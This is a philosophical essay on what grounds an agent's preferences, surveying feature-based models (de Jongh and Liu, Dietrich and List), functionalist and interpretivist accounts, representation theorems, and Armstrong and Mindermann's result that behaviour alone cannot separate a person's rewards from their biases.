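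When a buyer lacks information, even the features and their ranking may not determine what she prefers, because buyers can deal differently with what they don't know. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol all use Alice's original list, and they know that one house is within budget but not what the other costs. In de Jongh and Liu's account, Alice immediately prefers the house she believes is affordable. Bob has no preference until he learns the cost of the other house. Carol has no preference yet either, but she will prefer the affordable house if she learns that it is well built and the other is not, since it would then rank higher whatever the other cost.

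De Jongh and Liu also prove that any such list of criteria produces a preference relation that is complete, transitive and reflexive (every house is at least as good as itself). They show that any other principle that holds for the preferences produced by every list follows from these three properties.

The proof starts with an ordering of any finite number of houses, with h1 above h2, h2 above h3, and so on, and builds a list of criteria to match. We invent a criterion P1 that only h1 meets, a criterion P2 that only h2 meets, and so on, and rank them P1 ≫ P2 ≫ P3 and so on. Alice's method then puts h1 first, because it alone meets the top criterion, then h2, and so on. Houses that tie can share a criterion. So every finite ordering that is complete and transitive can be produced by some list of criteria. The list needn't be long, since ten yes-or-no criteria can sort houses into 1,024 ranks.

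This result is useful to logicians because it shows that deriving preferences from criteria adds no hidden restrictions. It is less useful for explaining why someone has those preferences. "Being house h1" is not what Alice likes about house h1, and that answer would not help an estate agent choose other houses to show her.

### Dietrich and List's model

A ranked list is also too rigid for many preferences. If Ruth likes lemon in her tea but not in her coffee, lemon has no fixed place on her list. In Dietrich and List's more flexible theory, the agent ranks combinations of properties, and her preferences can change while that ranking stays the same.

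In their model, an agent forms her preferences by focusing on some properties of the alternatives and ignoring the rest. The properties she focuses on are motivationally salient, and together they make up her motivational state, M. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, call them her motivating reasons. She also has a weighing relation, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. If M(x) is the set of salient properties that x has, the model works as follows:

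In motivational state M, x ≽ y exactly when M(x) ≥ M(y).

Their example has four cakes, which differ in whether they are sweet and whether they are healthy. The agent ranks the combination of sweet and healthy above healthy alone, healthy alone above sweet alone, and sweet alone above neither. This one weighing relation gives her different preferences in different motivational states:

| Salient properties | Her ranking of the cakes |
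|---|---|
| Sweet, healthy | sweet and healthy; then healthy only; then sweet only; then neither |
| Sweet | the two sweet cakes tie, above the other two |
| Healthy | the two healthy cakes tie, above the other two |
| None | all four tie |

Suppose someone is choosing between a cake that is only sweet and a cake that is only healthy. While only sweetness is salient to her, she prefers the sweet cake. If health becomes salient too, she prefers the healthy one. Dietrich and List suggest that a bout of gallstones could make health salient.

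In the model, her preference can reverse even if she knew every fact about both cakes all along. Standard theory would instead say that she learned something about the cakes, which is surely what happens sometimes. Dietrich and List support the model's explanation with the case of a man fighting an alcohol addiction. He stays out of a bar because he expects that, once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and reverse his preference against drinking. He can expect this without expecting to learn anything new about wine.

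They derive the model from two axioms:

- Axiom 1: If two alternatives have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- Axiom 2: If more properties become salient, but neither of two alternatives has any of the new ones, the agent's preference between those two stays the same.

The theorem assumes that if two sets of properties are both possible motivational states, so is the set of properties they share. Given this assumption, the agent's preferences across all her motivational states satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them all.

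Preferences generated by a weighing relation satisfy the axioms, which is easy to check. To prove the converse, suppose x has the same salient properties in state M as x′ has in state M′, and y has the same salient properties in M as y′ has in M′. Every salient property that x or y has in M then also belongs to M′. So if we shrink M to the properties it shares with M′, we remove only properties that neither x nor y has, and by Axiom 2 the preference between x and y stays the same. Likewise, shrinking M′ to the shared properties preserves the preference between x′ and y′. In the shared state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, so by Axiom 1 the agent is indifferent between them, and likewise between y and y′. By transitivity, she prefers x to y in M exactly when she prefers x′ to y′ in M′. Her preferences therefore depend only on the combinations of salient properties, and we can define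 the weighing relation from how she ranks alternatives that have them.

Axiom 2 is the more doubtful of the two. Dietrich and List consider a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. When he starts to care whether dinner includes Bordeaux, he becomes more sophisticated about food in general and now prefers the vegan restaurant. Neither place serves Bordeaux, so his change of preference seems to violate the axiom. They reply that a second property, that the food is sophisticated, must have become salient at the same time. That may be true of this man, but a defender of the axiom could say something similar about any apparent violation.

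### What the weighing relation might be

Dietrich and List allow two interpretations of the weighing relation. It can represent the agent's judgements about which combinations of properties are better, or only her dispositions to prefer some combinations to others when the properties in them are salient.

Their theorem does not guarantee that the weighing relation looks like a set of sensible judgements. They imagine a buyer choosing between three cars, each with exactly two of three properties. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid big and environmentally friendly. When only speed and size are salient, the buyer prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, and so ranks speed alone above size alone. When only size and friendliness are salient, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, and so ranks size alone above friendliness alone. But when only speed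 and friendliness are salient, she prefers the Hybrid to the Hummer, and so ranks friendliness alone above speed alone. Her preferences between cars can satisfy both axioms and be transitive in every motivational state, although her weighing relation is cyclic. It would be odd to say that she judges speed better than size, size better than friendliness, and friendliness better than speed.

The circle disappears if there are also cars with just one of the properties or none, because she would then have to rank all the combinations at once. Still, the example shows that a weighing relation can represent someone's preferences perfectly without believably describing what she thinks is better.

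The dispositional reading avoids this problem, but it does not explain why Ruth and Tom have the dispositions they do. In their later paper *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) aptly call the ranking of combinations of features a "fundamental preference relation". Their model makes progress by explaining many preferences between particular states through one preference between combinations of features, but it does not explain that fundamental preference.

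### Every ordering has a feature rule

De Jongh and Liu's theorem shows that lists of criteria are easy to invent. A similar construction works for any reflexive and transitive ordering, even an incomplete one, over any number of states.

Let w, v and x be world states, and let ≽ be the agent's ordering. For each state x, let P_x be the property of being at least as good as x by that ordering. So w has P_x exactly when w ≽ x. Then:

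w ≽ v exactly when w has every P_x that v has.

The proof has two parts:

- Suppose w ≽ v, and take any P_x that v has. Then v ≽ x, so by transitivity w ≽ x, and w has P_x too.
- Suppose w has every P_x that v has. By reflexivity v ≽ v, so v has P_v. Then w has P_v as well, which means that w ≽ v.

In Ruth's case, the properties look like this:

| State | P_water | P_tea | P_coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
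| Coffee | yes | yes | yes |
| Tea | yes | yes | no |
| Water | yes | no | no |

The feature rule is to prefer one state to another if the first has all the second's features and at least one more. It reproduces Ruth's ordering exactly. It would also reproduce the ordering of someone who couldn't compare the loss of the pyramids with the loss of the giant panda, since each of those states would then have a feature that the other lacks.

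But the rule explains nothing, because to say that the coffee state has P_tea is just to say that Ruth ranks it at least as high as the tea state. If having that feature grounded her ranking, the ranking would ground itself. Tom's ordering produces features in the same way, and they differ from Ruth's only because his ordering differs from hers.

So fitting some feature rule shows only that an agent's preference ordering is reflexive and transitive. In the construction with P_x, the features contain the ordering and the rule for using them is trivial. In de Jongh and Liu's construction, the ranking of the criteria contains the ordering. Criteria such as "being house h1" don't refer to anyone's preferences, but their ranking is copied from the ranking of the houses.

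Other formal theories also need the relevant information as an input. In *Quantified preference logic*, Osherson and Weinstein (2018) represent reasons as scales of value. Someone might prefer dinner with Barack Obama to dinner with both Obama and Mitt Romney because, although dinner with both would be livelier, it would offer less chance to influence policy. Their logic lets us derive what follows from how each possible dinner scores when both reasons count. It isn't meant to explain why this person scores the dinners that way.

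Dietrich and List (2016) show that if a theorist may use properties as specific as "this is option x, chosen from menu K", every possible pattern of choice has a reason-based explanation. They concede that such an explanation would not be illuminating. The child in Thoma's example gave a similar answer when she said only that she preferred the new card. To avoid such explanations, Dietrich and List propose deciding in advance which properties might matter, excluding those tailored to particular choices and those that are psychologically implausible, such as whether a yoghurt label has an even number of letters.

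With that restriction, evidence can count against the theory. Suppose at most three yes-or-no properties are ever salient at once. Then the agent can rank things on at most eight levels, and a ninth level would refute the theory. We could always respond by adding a property to the list, as in the Bordeaux case. Dietrich and List accept this, and point out that physicists do the same. When Mercury's orbit did not match Newton's theory, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier postulated an extra planet, Vulcan, to save the theory. Vulcan did not exist, so the comparison also shows that such additions can be wrong.

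### Red cups and blue cups

Even without the made-to-order properties, we still don't know which of the ordinary ones matter. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a case much like Ruth's brown cup in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, but the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, so taste and colour predict the same choice.

If Ruth is the customer, swapping the cups separates the two rules:

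| Choice | Taste rule | Colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee in a red cup or tea in a blue cup | coffee | coffee |
| Coffee in a blue cup or tea in a red cup | coffee | tea |

If Ruth takes the coffee in the blue cup, the colour rule is wrong. But she might be choosing the coffee for its caffeine, and swapping cups doesn't test that. We would need a decaffeinated coffee that tastes the same, or a tea with as much caffeine as the coffee. In general, we can separate two rules by observing choices if and only if the rules predict different choices for some pair of states. Those states may be hard to produce, but as long as they are possible, Ruth's full set of dispositions will fit one rule better than the other.

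Some rules for deriving preferences are based on different properties but rank every pair of options the same way. Dietrich and List mention the properties of being 80% fat-free and containing 20% fat. No yoghurt could have one and lack the other, so replacing one with the other in a rule would never change the ranking. Yet shoppers may respond differently to the two descriptions. We could print different labels on identical yoghurts and see which a shopper picks, but that would test the effect of the labels. If she would buy the yoghurt whatever the label said, we could not tell from her choices whether she was thinking of it as mostly fat-free or as one-fifth fat.

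Rules can also predict the same choices in every situation while describing the agent's mind differently. Dietrich and List describe a man who normally doesn't care which fruit he takes from a bowl. If the bowl contains a chocolate-covered fruit, the smell makes him hungry and he takes one of the largest fruits. One explanation is that size becomes salient to him only when he smells chocolate. Another is that he always considers both size and the presence of chocolate, but ranks all sizes equally when there is no chocolate. Both explanations predict the same choice from every bowl. Dietrich and List prove that for any explanation in which salience varies, there is another in which it stays fixed and the choices are the same.

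To decide between such explanations, Dietrich and List again appeal to evidence other than choices, and they also recommend preferring simpler explanations. Simplicity may not settle Coco's case, though, because he considers fewer properties at a time if salience varies, but always the same ones if salience is fixed.

The made-to-order features are the hardest to rule out by swapping. If Ruth ranks the coffee at least as high as the tea, the coffee has the property of being ranked at least that high, whatever cup it comes in. A rule that uses P_x features therefore always matches Ruth's preferences and passes every swapping test, although we know that the rule can't be what grounds those preferences.

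### Schwarz's dilemma

Schwarz calls the salient properties "selected" and uses the cups to ask what it means for a property to be selected. If the theory doesn't define this, we could say that colour is the only selected property before the swap, even though colour is not part of Ruth's reason for choosing the coffee.

He suggests that Dietrich and List could define a selected property as one that is a reason for the agent's preferences. This rules out colour. But they also wanted to use selected properties to explain what reasons are, and with this definition that explanation would be circular. The definition also doesn't explain what makes taste the feature that controls Ruth's preference, because calling taste "selected" would mean only that taste is a reason for her preference.

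Schwarz argues that even with this definition, not every reason for a choice is a selected property. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella. But suppose we describe the alternatives as full world states, and it is raining in both. With the umbrella, you are warm and dry, but your arm is in a slightly awkward position. Without it, you have both hands free but are wet and cold. You prefer the state with the umbrella because you are warm and dry in it, not because it is raining.

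Schwarz concludes that reasons have two roles. Some are things that ultimately matter to you, such as being warm. Others are facts, such as the rain, that suggest an option will get you those things. Dietrich and List's model covers only the first kind. Von Wright's man with the doctor fits this analysis well, since he cares about his health and the doctor's advice tells him which wine will protect it. The model's limit is a minor problem here, because we need only the first kind of reason to ground a basic preference. The question of what "selected" means is more serious.

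There might be a way out of the dilemma if we could define salience without mentioning preferences or reasons. Dietrich and List sketch three possible definitions, without committing themselves to any:

- A property is salient if the agent distinguishes in thought between alternatives that have it and alternatives that lack it. Someone who never thinks about whether the number of grains of sand in the world is odd or even can't be motivated by it.
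- A property is salient if she also understands what it is like. A policy maker may know that invading an oil-producing country means war without grasping what a war involves, and prefer the invasion to investing in renewable energy until he does grasp it.
- A property is salient if she pays attention to it or uses it as a criterion in forming her preferences.

Ruth can distinguish red from blue, knows what red looks like, and may be staring at the red cup while she orders, but the colour could still make no difference to what she prefers. Dietrich and List themselves say that being able to think about a property may not be enough to make it motivating. "Uses it as a criterion" is closer to what we need, because it rules out the colour. But saying that Ruth uses taste as a criterion in forming her preference more or less repeats the claim that taste controls it, and doesn't explain what it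 is to use something as a criterion.

Dietrich and List would probably not object to this. They treat salience as a basic notion in their formal theory and say that psychologists have to settle which properties are salient for whom. Scientists often introduce a term without defining it and justify it by what they can do with it. But then the model does not explain why taste matters to Ruth, and leaves that to a psychological theory.

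### Predicting new combinations

The best defense of feature rules is that some of them predict choices no one has yet observed. In their 2016 paper, Dietrich and List point out that we can't use an ordering of familiar options to predict choices involving an unfamiliar one, because the ordering doesn't include it. Features can help, since a new option may be a new combination of familiar features.

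Suppose we have seen Ruth choose between coffee and tea only in red and blue cups, and she then visits a café that serves coffee in a glass and tea in a tin mug. The taste rule predicts that she will take the coffee. The rule built from P_x features predicts nothing, because we can't tell whether coffee in a glass has P_tea until we know whether she ranks it at least as high as tea. These made-to-order features are therefore useless for predicting a new case, even though no swap can refute a rule built from them. The feature "being house h1" is just as useless for predicting choices about a house that comes onto the market tomorrow. This is a good reason to take the taste rule more seriously than its made-to-order rivals.

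Dietrich and List describe three ways of making such predictions, which differ in how far they go beyond the evidence. Suppose that every time we have seen Bonnie choose from a basket of fruit, she has taken one of the largest. With the cautious method, we predict her choice from a new basket only if it offers exactly the same combinations of properties, including those she doesn't care about, as a basket we have already seen her choose from. With the semi-courageous method, we ignore the properties she doesn't care about, so we can also predict her choice from a basket of unfamiliar fruits if their sizes match those in an earlier basket and the circumstances are the same. With the courageous method, we also ignore any differences in circumstances that have never affected what is salient to her.

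They also prove when these predictions will be correct. The cautious ones are correct if some reason-based explanation fits all of Bonnie's choices, including those we haven't seen. The bolder ones require that the particular explanation we have found also fits the new cases, and the courageous method further requires that no new kind of circumstance affects what is salient. These conditions can fail. If we have never seen Bonnie choose from a basket that includes luxury fruits, we can't know whether their presence would make her care about something other than size. Our evidence that a rule will continue to hold is the number and variety of cases in which it has held so far, not the theorem.

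Choices between truly new combinations of salient features are also difficult to predict. Suppose Ruth prefers plain coffee to plain tea, and we want to predict her choice when both come with lemon. We could assume that adding the same feature to both options never changes her preference. Dietrich and List show that this follows from a strengthened version of Axiom 2, given a stronger background assumption, but they don't adopt that version in general because features can interact. If Ruth can't stand lemon in coffee, she will take the tea, and our prediction will be wrong even though we were right that she cares about taste. So when a prediction about a new combination fails, we may have identified the right features and only combined them wrongly.

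Dietrich and List argue that an explanation with no basis in a person's psychology fits her past choices only by coincidence, and will therefore probably fail in new cases. So if the taste rule keeps predicting Ruth's choices in new cafés, with new cups and new kinds of coffee, that is good evidence that her psychology responds to taste, or to something that always goes with taste. This answers part of Schwarz's criticism, because we can have grounds for picking out taste rather than colour before we have defined "selected". But successful predictions can't help us choose between explanations that predict the same choices in every case, like the two explanations of Coco.

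The taste rule also doesn't explain what it is for Ruth to respond to taste. A rule that predicts high tide from the moon's position works for dates no one has observed yet. Its success shows that the tides depend on the moon, but it works because of gravity, which isn't part of the rule. Similarly, the taste rule describes only the drinks, not what makes the rule work for Ruth and fail for Tom.

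## Preferences defined by their role in a theory of the agent

The theory of gravity explains why the moon's position predicts the tides. To explain why the taste rule works for Ruth and fails for Tom, we would similarly need a theory of what goes on in people like them. We already use a rough one every day: people form beliefs from what they see and hear, prefer some outcomes to others, and do what they believe will bring about the outcomes they prefer. Several philosophers think a preference is just whatever plays the role of a preference in the best theory of this kind.

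### The Ramsey-Lewis method

In 1929 Frank Ramsey showed how to restate a scientific theory without the new terms it introduces. David Lewis used this technique to define mental states in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). Applied to Ruth, the method has four steps.

First, we write down a theory that links belief and preference to evidence and action. A tiny part of it might be:

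- Fresh coffee in front of Ruth causes her to believe that ordering it will get her the coffee taste.
- This belief, together with her preference for the coffee taste over the tea taste, causes her to order the coffee.

Second, we replace the mental terms with variables. The theory becomes: "There are states x and y such that fresh coffee in front of Ruth causes her to be in x, and x and y together cause her to order the coffee." Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence.

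Third, we define the belief and the preference as the pair of states that makes the sentence true. If T(x, y) stands for everything after "such that", Ruth's preference is the y that, together with some x, satisfies T(x, y).

Fourth, we leave it to science to find out which states these are. If physiologists discover that a certain neural state does what the theory requires of y, then Ruth's preference is that neural state. Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, accordingly calls himself both a realist and a reductive materialist about the mind.

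Too many pairs of states would satisfy a theory with only two clauses. A serious version would also cover how evidence changes beliefs, how several preferences combine, what people say about what they want, and much else. Lewis required only that one set of states come close to fitting the whole theory and that no other set come as close, so some of the clauses could be false.

The method can define preference partly by belief and belief partly by preference without circularity, because it defines both at once. Lewis gives the example of a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that X was Body's partner in the gold mines of Uganda seventeen years ago, and that Y and Z conferred in a bar last week. The detective describes each conspirator partly by reference to the others, but we don't need to know who Y is before we look for X, because we can check any three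 people against the whole story. Similarly, the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 4 together tell us that x is 7 and y is 3, though neither is enough alone. The finished definition of Ruth's preference contains only variables and words that we already understood.

A theory can also leave its unknowns undetermined, as the equation x + y = 10 does by itself. The method then fails to pick out a preference, though not because it is circular.

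Joint definition helps with a problem that Dietrich and List's model left unsolved, which is how to say what makes taste a "salient" property for Ruth without assuming that taste is her reason. We can now say that Ruth is in a state that combines with her beliefs about taste, but not with her beliefs about colour, to produce orders. She orders something else if a friend tells her that today's coffee tastes of dishwater, but orders coffee as usual if the friend tells her that today's cups are green. Tom is in a state that combines with the same beliefs about taste to produce orders for tea. This answers the control claim, provided that the theory singles out such a state.

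The roles in the theory need not all be causal. *Causation and the Ramsey-Carnap-Lewis account of theoretical terms* argues from Lewis's other writings that he never meant to restrict the method to causal roles, and the detective's story does not fit that restriction either. So a theory of preference could also include clauses about what it makes sense for someone to want.

### Guala's belief-dependent dispositions

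Francesco Guala also thinks that preferences explain behaviour only in combination with beliefs, but he doesn't want to call them mental states. Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, represents the explanation like this:

C [+ causal basis] → B

C stands for the circumstances, including what the agent believes, and B for the behaviour. When we explain B by a preference, we leave the causal basis unspecified. We do the same when we say that salt disappeared in water because it is soluble, without mentioning ions.

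The basis of a preference can vary even within one person. Guala imagines that Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, he remembered the illness and felt revulsion. The second time, he felt no revulsion but decided against the pizza because of the illness. The third time, he refused it out of habit, without thinking. Guala says that Tony has the same preference on all three occasions, although a different mechanism produces each refusal.

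The basis varies much more between different kinds of agent. Suppose a buyer compares three cars on comfort, speed and price. Car X beats Y on comfort and speed, Y beats Z on comfort and price, and Z beats X on speed and price. To save effort, she always picks whichever of two cars wins on more counts, so her preferences form a circle. Now suppose a university hiring committee of three votes on candidates two at a time. Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The committee's preferences form the same circle, but it results from how the votes are combined, not from anyone trying to save effort. Presenting the options differently might remove the circle in the buyer's preferences, but removing the committee's would require changing the university's voting rules.

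Some philosophers reply that a committee can have mental states too, because they count anything that plays the right role as a mental state. Guala answers that this view would help scientists only if one science of the mental could explain the preferences of people, committees, crabs and robots, and he doubts that any will. He would leave committees to sociology, robots to engineering and humans to psychology.

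Much of this dispute is about what economists should mean by "mental". Even one person's preference may have different grounds at different times, which is what matters for Ruth. Knowing that she has the disposition doesn't tell us its basis, just as knowing that the bowl is brittle doesn't tell us what makes it brittle. For people, Guala leaves it to psychology to find the basis.

### Interpreting the whole person

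Lewis looks for particular states that fit the theory. Interpretivists start from the person as a whole and ask which assignment of beliefs and preferences makes the best sense of her. On their view, she has the preferences that the best interpretation assigns to her, whether or not anyone ever works out that interpretation. So Ruth has her preference because the best interpretation assigns it to her, rather than the other way around. This isn't circular as long as we can say what makes an interpretation good without mentioning her actual preferences.

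Lewis wrote an interpretivist paper as well. In "Radical Interpretation" (1974) he imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts settle what Karl believes, desires and means by his words. He stresses that he isn't asking how anyone could find this out. He wants to know how one set of facts determines the other, which is the same question as the one about the ground of Ruth's preference. Two of his constraints bear on it directly:

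- Rationalisation: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, by our lights, given the life he has led.

Charity allows Karl to disagree with us. If his evidence has been misleading, we should expect him to have the false beliefs that we would have formed from the same evidence. Likewise, we should expect him to have desires that someone with roughly our basic values could have developed after his upbringing.

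Donald Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) concerns an interpreter who knows neither a speaker's language nor her beliefs. The interpreter can see which sentences the speaker accepts and when. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, so the interpreter can't infer either from her acceptance alone. Davidson proposes assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true by the interpreter's own standards, and then working out what she means. He later extended the approach by starting from which sentences she would rather have true, and deriving her meanings, beliefs and degrees of desire together. That extension can't explain what grounds preferences in general, because it takes one kind of preference as evidence.

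Daniel Dennett puts more weight on prediction. In "Real Patterns" (1991) he discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. One group of five cells, the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. Someone who knows about gliders can predict what a large area of the grid will look like without calculating every cell, though she will be wrong if another object hits the glider. Dennett thinks such a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than a complete list would, even if the description contains some errors. He thinks beliefs and preferences are real in the same way. We find them by assuming that the agent is roughly rational, and they let us predict in seconds behavior that no one could calculate from the positions of the agent's atoms.

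Dennett accepts that two interpreters could find different patterns in the same person, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which interpreter was right. Lewis, however, was confident that if the known constraints allowed two very different perfect interpretations of a person, that would only prove that we had not yet found all the constraints.

### Which physical systems have preferences?

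If preferences depend on how well an interpretation fits, it is unclear which systems have them. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous writer discussing preference utilitarianism (the view that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible), calls this the identification problem. By a purely behavioural standard, every physical system has preferences, and any system in equilibrium has satisfied them. That would include a marble resting at the bottom of a bowl, which is absurd.

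Dennett can exclude the marble because treating it as an agent does not help us predict what it does. "It wants to be at the bottom" is no shorter than "it rolls downhill" and yields no additional predictions. Guala's test is whether behaviour changes systematically as costs and benefits change. When researchers make laboratory mice work for different kinds of water, the amount each mouse earns follows a regular demand curve. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to abandon a good shell than a poor one. By contrast, Guala suggests that a cocaine habit lies outside the theory of preference to the extent that the user takes the same amount whatever it costs.

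These tests don't draw a sharp line. A thermostat keeps the heating on longer when someone opens a window, and we can predict it fairly well by saying it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. But it has only one goal and one way to reach it, so hardly any of our theory of preference applies to it. The theory applies somewhat better to a crab that gives up a poor shell sooner than a good one, and better still to Ruth, who also plans, talks and changes her mind. On a role-based view, having preferences is a matter of degree, which seems right for crabs and thermostats. It would be harder to accept that what Ruth prefers is a matter of degree.

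niplav adds a location problem. Even if we know that someone has preferences, we may not know which of the computations in her brain they are. On Lewis's method there has to be an answer if she has preferences at all, whereas Dennett can allow that the pattern has no particular location.

### What representation theorems prove

Decision theorists have a more exact way of assigning beliefs and utilities. A representation theorem starts from a list of constraints on preferences between gambles, of which transitivity is one. If an agent's preferences satisfy the constraints, the theorem guarantees that there are probabilities p and utilities u such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

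EU(A) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(A, s)

Only one set of probabilities, p, can represent a given set of preferences, and only one set of utilities, u, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, points out that concluding we have measured something inside the agent takes an extra premise, which the theorem does not prove. The premise, which he calls Representation Accuracy, is that if p and u represent someone's preferences in this way, they are her actual degrees of belief and utilities.

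The uniqueness in the theorem depends on the rule for combining probabilities with utilities. Suppose Ruth is indifferent between a certain cup of tea and a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads and water on tails. Here are two ways to represent this:

| | Coffee | Tea | Water | Value of the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the average | 4 | 2 | 0 | (4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 2 |
| Multiply and take the square root | 16 | 4 | 1 | √(16 × 1) = 4 |

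Both rows give the toss the same value as the tea. We can extend the second method to every gamble by replacing each utility u with 2 to the power u and multiplying where the standard method adds. The two methods then always give Ruth the same preferences. But the gap between coffee and tea is the same size as the gap between tea and water in the first row, and four times as large in the second. We can't use the theorem to decide which row describes Ruth, because it assumes the averaging rule.

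Zynda makes this kind of point about belief. He shows that preferences that satisfy the constraints also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, as long as we combine them with utilities by a non-standard rule. For example, we could square every probability and use a rule that takes the square root before weighting the utilities. Ruth would then believe in heads and in tails to degree ¼ each, which adds up to only ½. Zynda concludes that we can represent someone as having certain probabilities without their necessarily having them. To single out the standard representation, we must either bring in other considerations, such as simplicity, or take degrees of belief less literally.

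Christensen's main objection is that beliefs do much more than help produce preferences. A man's growing confidence that a stranger is walking around his house explains his growing fear. An athlete may perform badly because he is sure he will fail, and patients often improve because they believe they have taken an effective drug. If we define degrees of belief only by their link to preference, we have no explanation of why the same state should also produce fear. An interpretation may also match all of a person's preferences but fit badly with everything else about her.

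Christensen is writing about belief, but his reasoning extends to utility. How much Ruth wants coffee affects how disappointed she is when the machine breaks, as well as what she orders. This is an objection to the decision theorist Patrick Maher, who regards probability and utility as "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences", but not to Lewis's method, which can include all these connections in the theory. Even if Maher were right, we would still have to ask what Ruth's preferences consist in, since the theorem derives her utilities from them.

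### Planners and rewards

Representation theorems apply to agents whose preferences are perfectly coherent, but real people make mistakes. When Tom ends up with a drink he doesn't like, we'd normally say that he chose badly, not that he liked it. To say this, we need to know both what he prefers and how well he pursues it, and our only evidence for either is his behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't give us both. They were working on inverse reinforcement learning, in which engineers try to infer a person's goals from what the person does. Their setup has three parts:

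- A policy, π, specifies which action the agent takes in each situation.
- A reward function, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants.
- A planner, p, turns any reward function into a policy, and represents all the agent's skill, bias and error.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the agent's behaviour, described by its policy π, if p(R) = π. This is one equation with two unknowns, p and R. A planner that returns π whatever the reward satisfies it for any R, so every reward function is compatible with everything the agent does.

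Suppose Tom can only take coffee or tea, and he faces this choice in two situations. At four in the afternoon he takes tea. At nine in the morning, half asleep behind Ruth in the queue, he mumbles "same for me" and gets coffee. We would naturally say that he prefers tea at both times and makes a mistake at nine. That explanation is the first row below, but the other rows yield the same behaviour.

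| Planner | Reward at nine (coffee, tea) | Reward at four (coffee, tea) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies Ruth at nine; otherwise takes the higher reward | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Always takes the higher reward | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Always takes the lower reward | −1, 0 | 0, −1 |
| Takes coffee at nine and tea at four, whatever the reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Copies Ruth at nine; otherwise takes the lower reward | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |

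In the second row, Tom is perfectly rational and really wants coffee at nine. In the third, he is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite of everything he chooses. In the fourth, he wants nothing. The last row reverses both parts of the natural description of Tom, so he hates tea, and he drinks it every afternoon because he is so bad at getting what he wants.

Researchers already knew about two milder kinds of ambiguity. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes neither the best actions nor the preference ordering. And two reward functions that recommend the same actions in one environment may recommend different actions in another, so an observer can tell them apart by watching a rational agent in enough environments, much as swapping the cups separated taste from colour. Neither point helps here. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the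 observer already knows the whole policy and can predict everything the agent will do, so further observation would add no information.

The differences matter to anyone who wants to do Tom a favour. A friend who goes by the first row will bring him tea at nine, one who goes by the second will bring him coffee, and one who goes by the last will never bring him tea again. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where we could use either of two theories that always make the same predictions, because we need only their predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, the loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that Tom's behaviour doesn't rule out.

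A behaviourist can choose the second row and treat everyone as perfectly rational. But niplav observes that anyone who does this can always say that each person is satisfying her preferences perfectly at every moment, so we could never identify an unsatisfied preference.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's most surprising result is that this preference for simplicity doesn't rule out the hypothesis that Tom is anti-rational, even though that hypothesis seems extravagant.

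They measure the complexity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it, written K. The argument goes like this:

1. From any compatible planner and reward function, a short instruction recovers the policy: apply p to R. So the policy can't be much more complex than the pair.
2. From the policy, other short instructions produce the strange pairs. For the planner in the fourth row, the instruction is "return π, whatever the reward". For the reward function in the second row, it is "give 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else".
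3. So for every compatible pair (p, R), each strange pair has a complexity of at most K(p, R) + c, where c is a small constant that covers the extra instructions.

The strange pairs are therefore always within c of the simplest pair in complexity. We get the reversed pair in the last row by negating both the reward and the planner of the natural pair, so its complexity differs from the natural pair's by at most c.

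Program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could invent a language in which the natural description of Tom takes a one-character program and every other description takes an enormous one. They call a language reasonable if it can express the instructions above briefly. This requirement seems fair, since ordinary languages meet it, and anyone who designed a language to favour the natural pair would already have to know which pair that was.

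They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that the natural pair is usually more complex than the strange ones. In Tom's case, the natural description takes only a line, but real people have many biases, and a full description would have to specify exactly how much each one distorts each choice. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people paid, but not how much of it was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and participants in a study of a puzzle about gambles sometimes changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

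Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity cannot tell us whether Tom likes tea or hates it. People may have something like preferences and biases, and the shortest program for Tom's policy might work by first specifying them. But a program that contains the natural pair can produce the strange ones with a few extra instructions, so the natural pair would only tie with them in simplicity.

### Choices that pass through an interpreter

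Some assumptions make a preference identifiable, and a recent result in economics shows exactly how strong they have to be in one simple case. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies an AI agent that recommends one option from each menu but may first misread the menu by overlooking some options or adding others. For example, someone who asks for an interesting economics paper might get one from a political science journal. The same mathematics applies to a human adviser.

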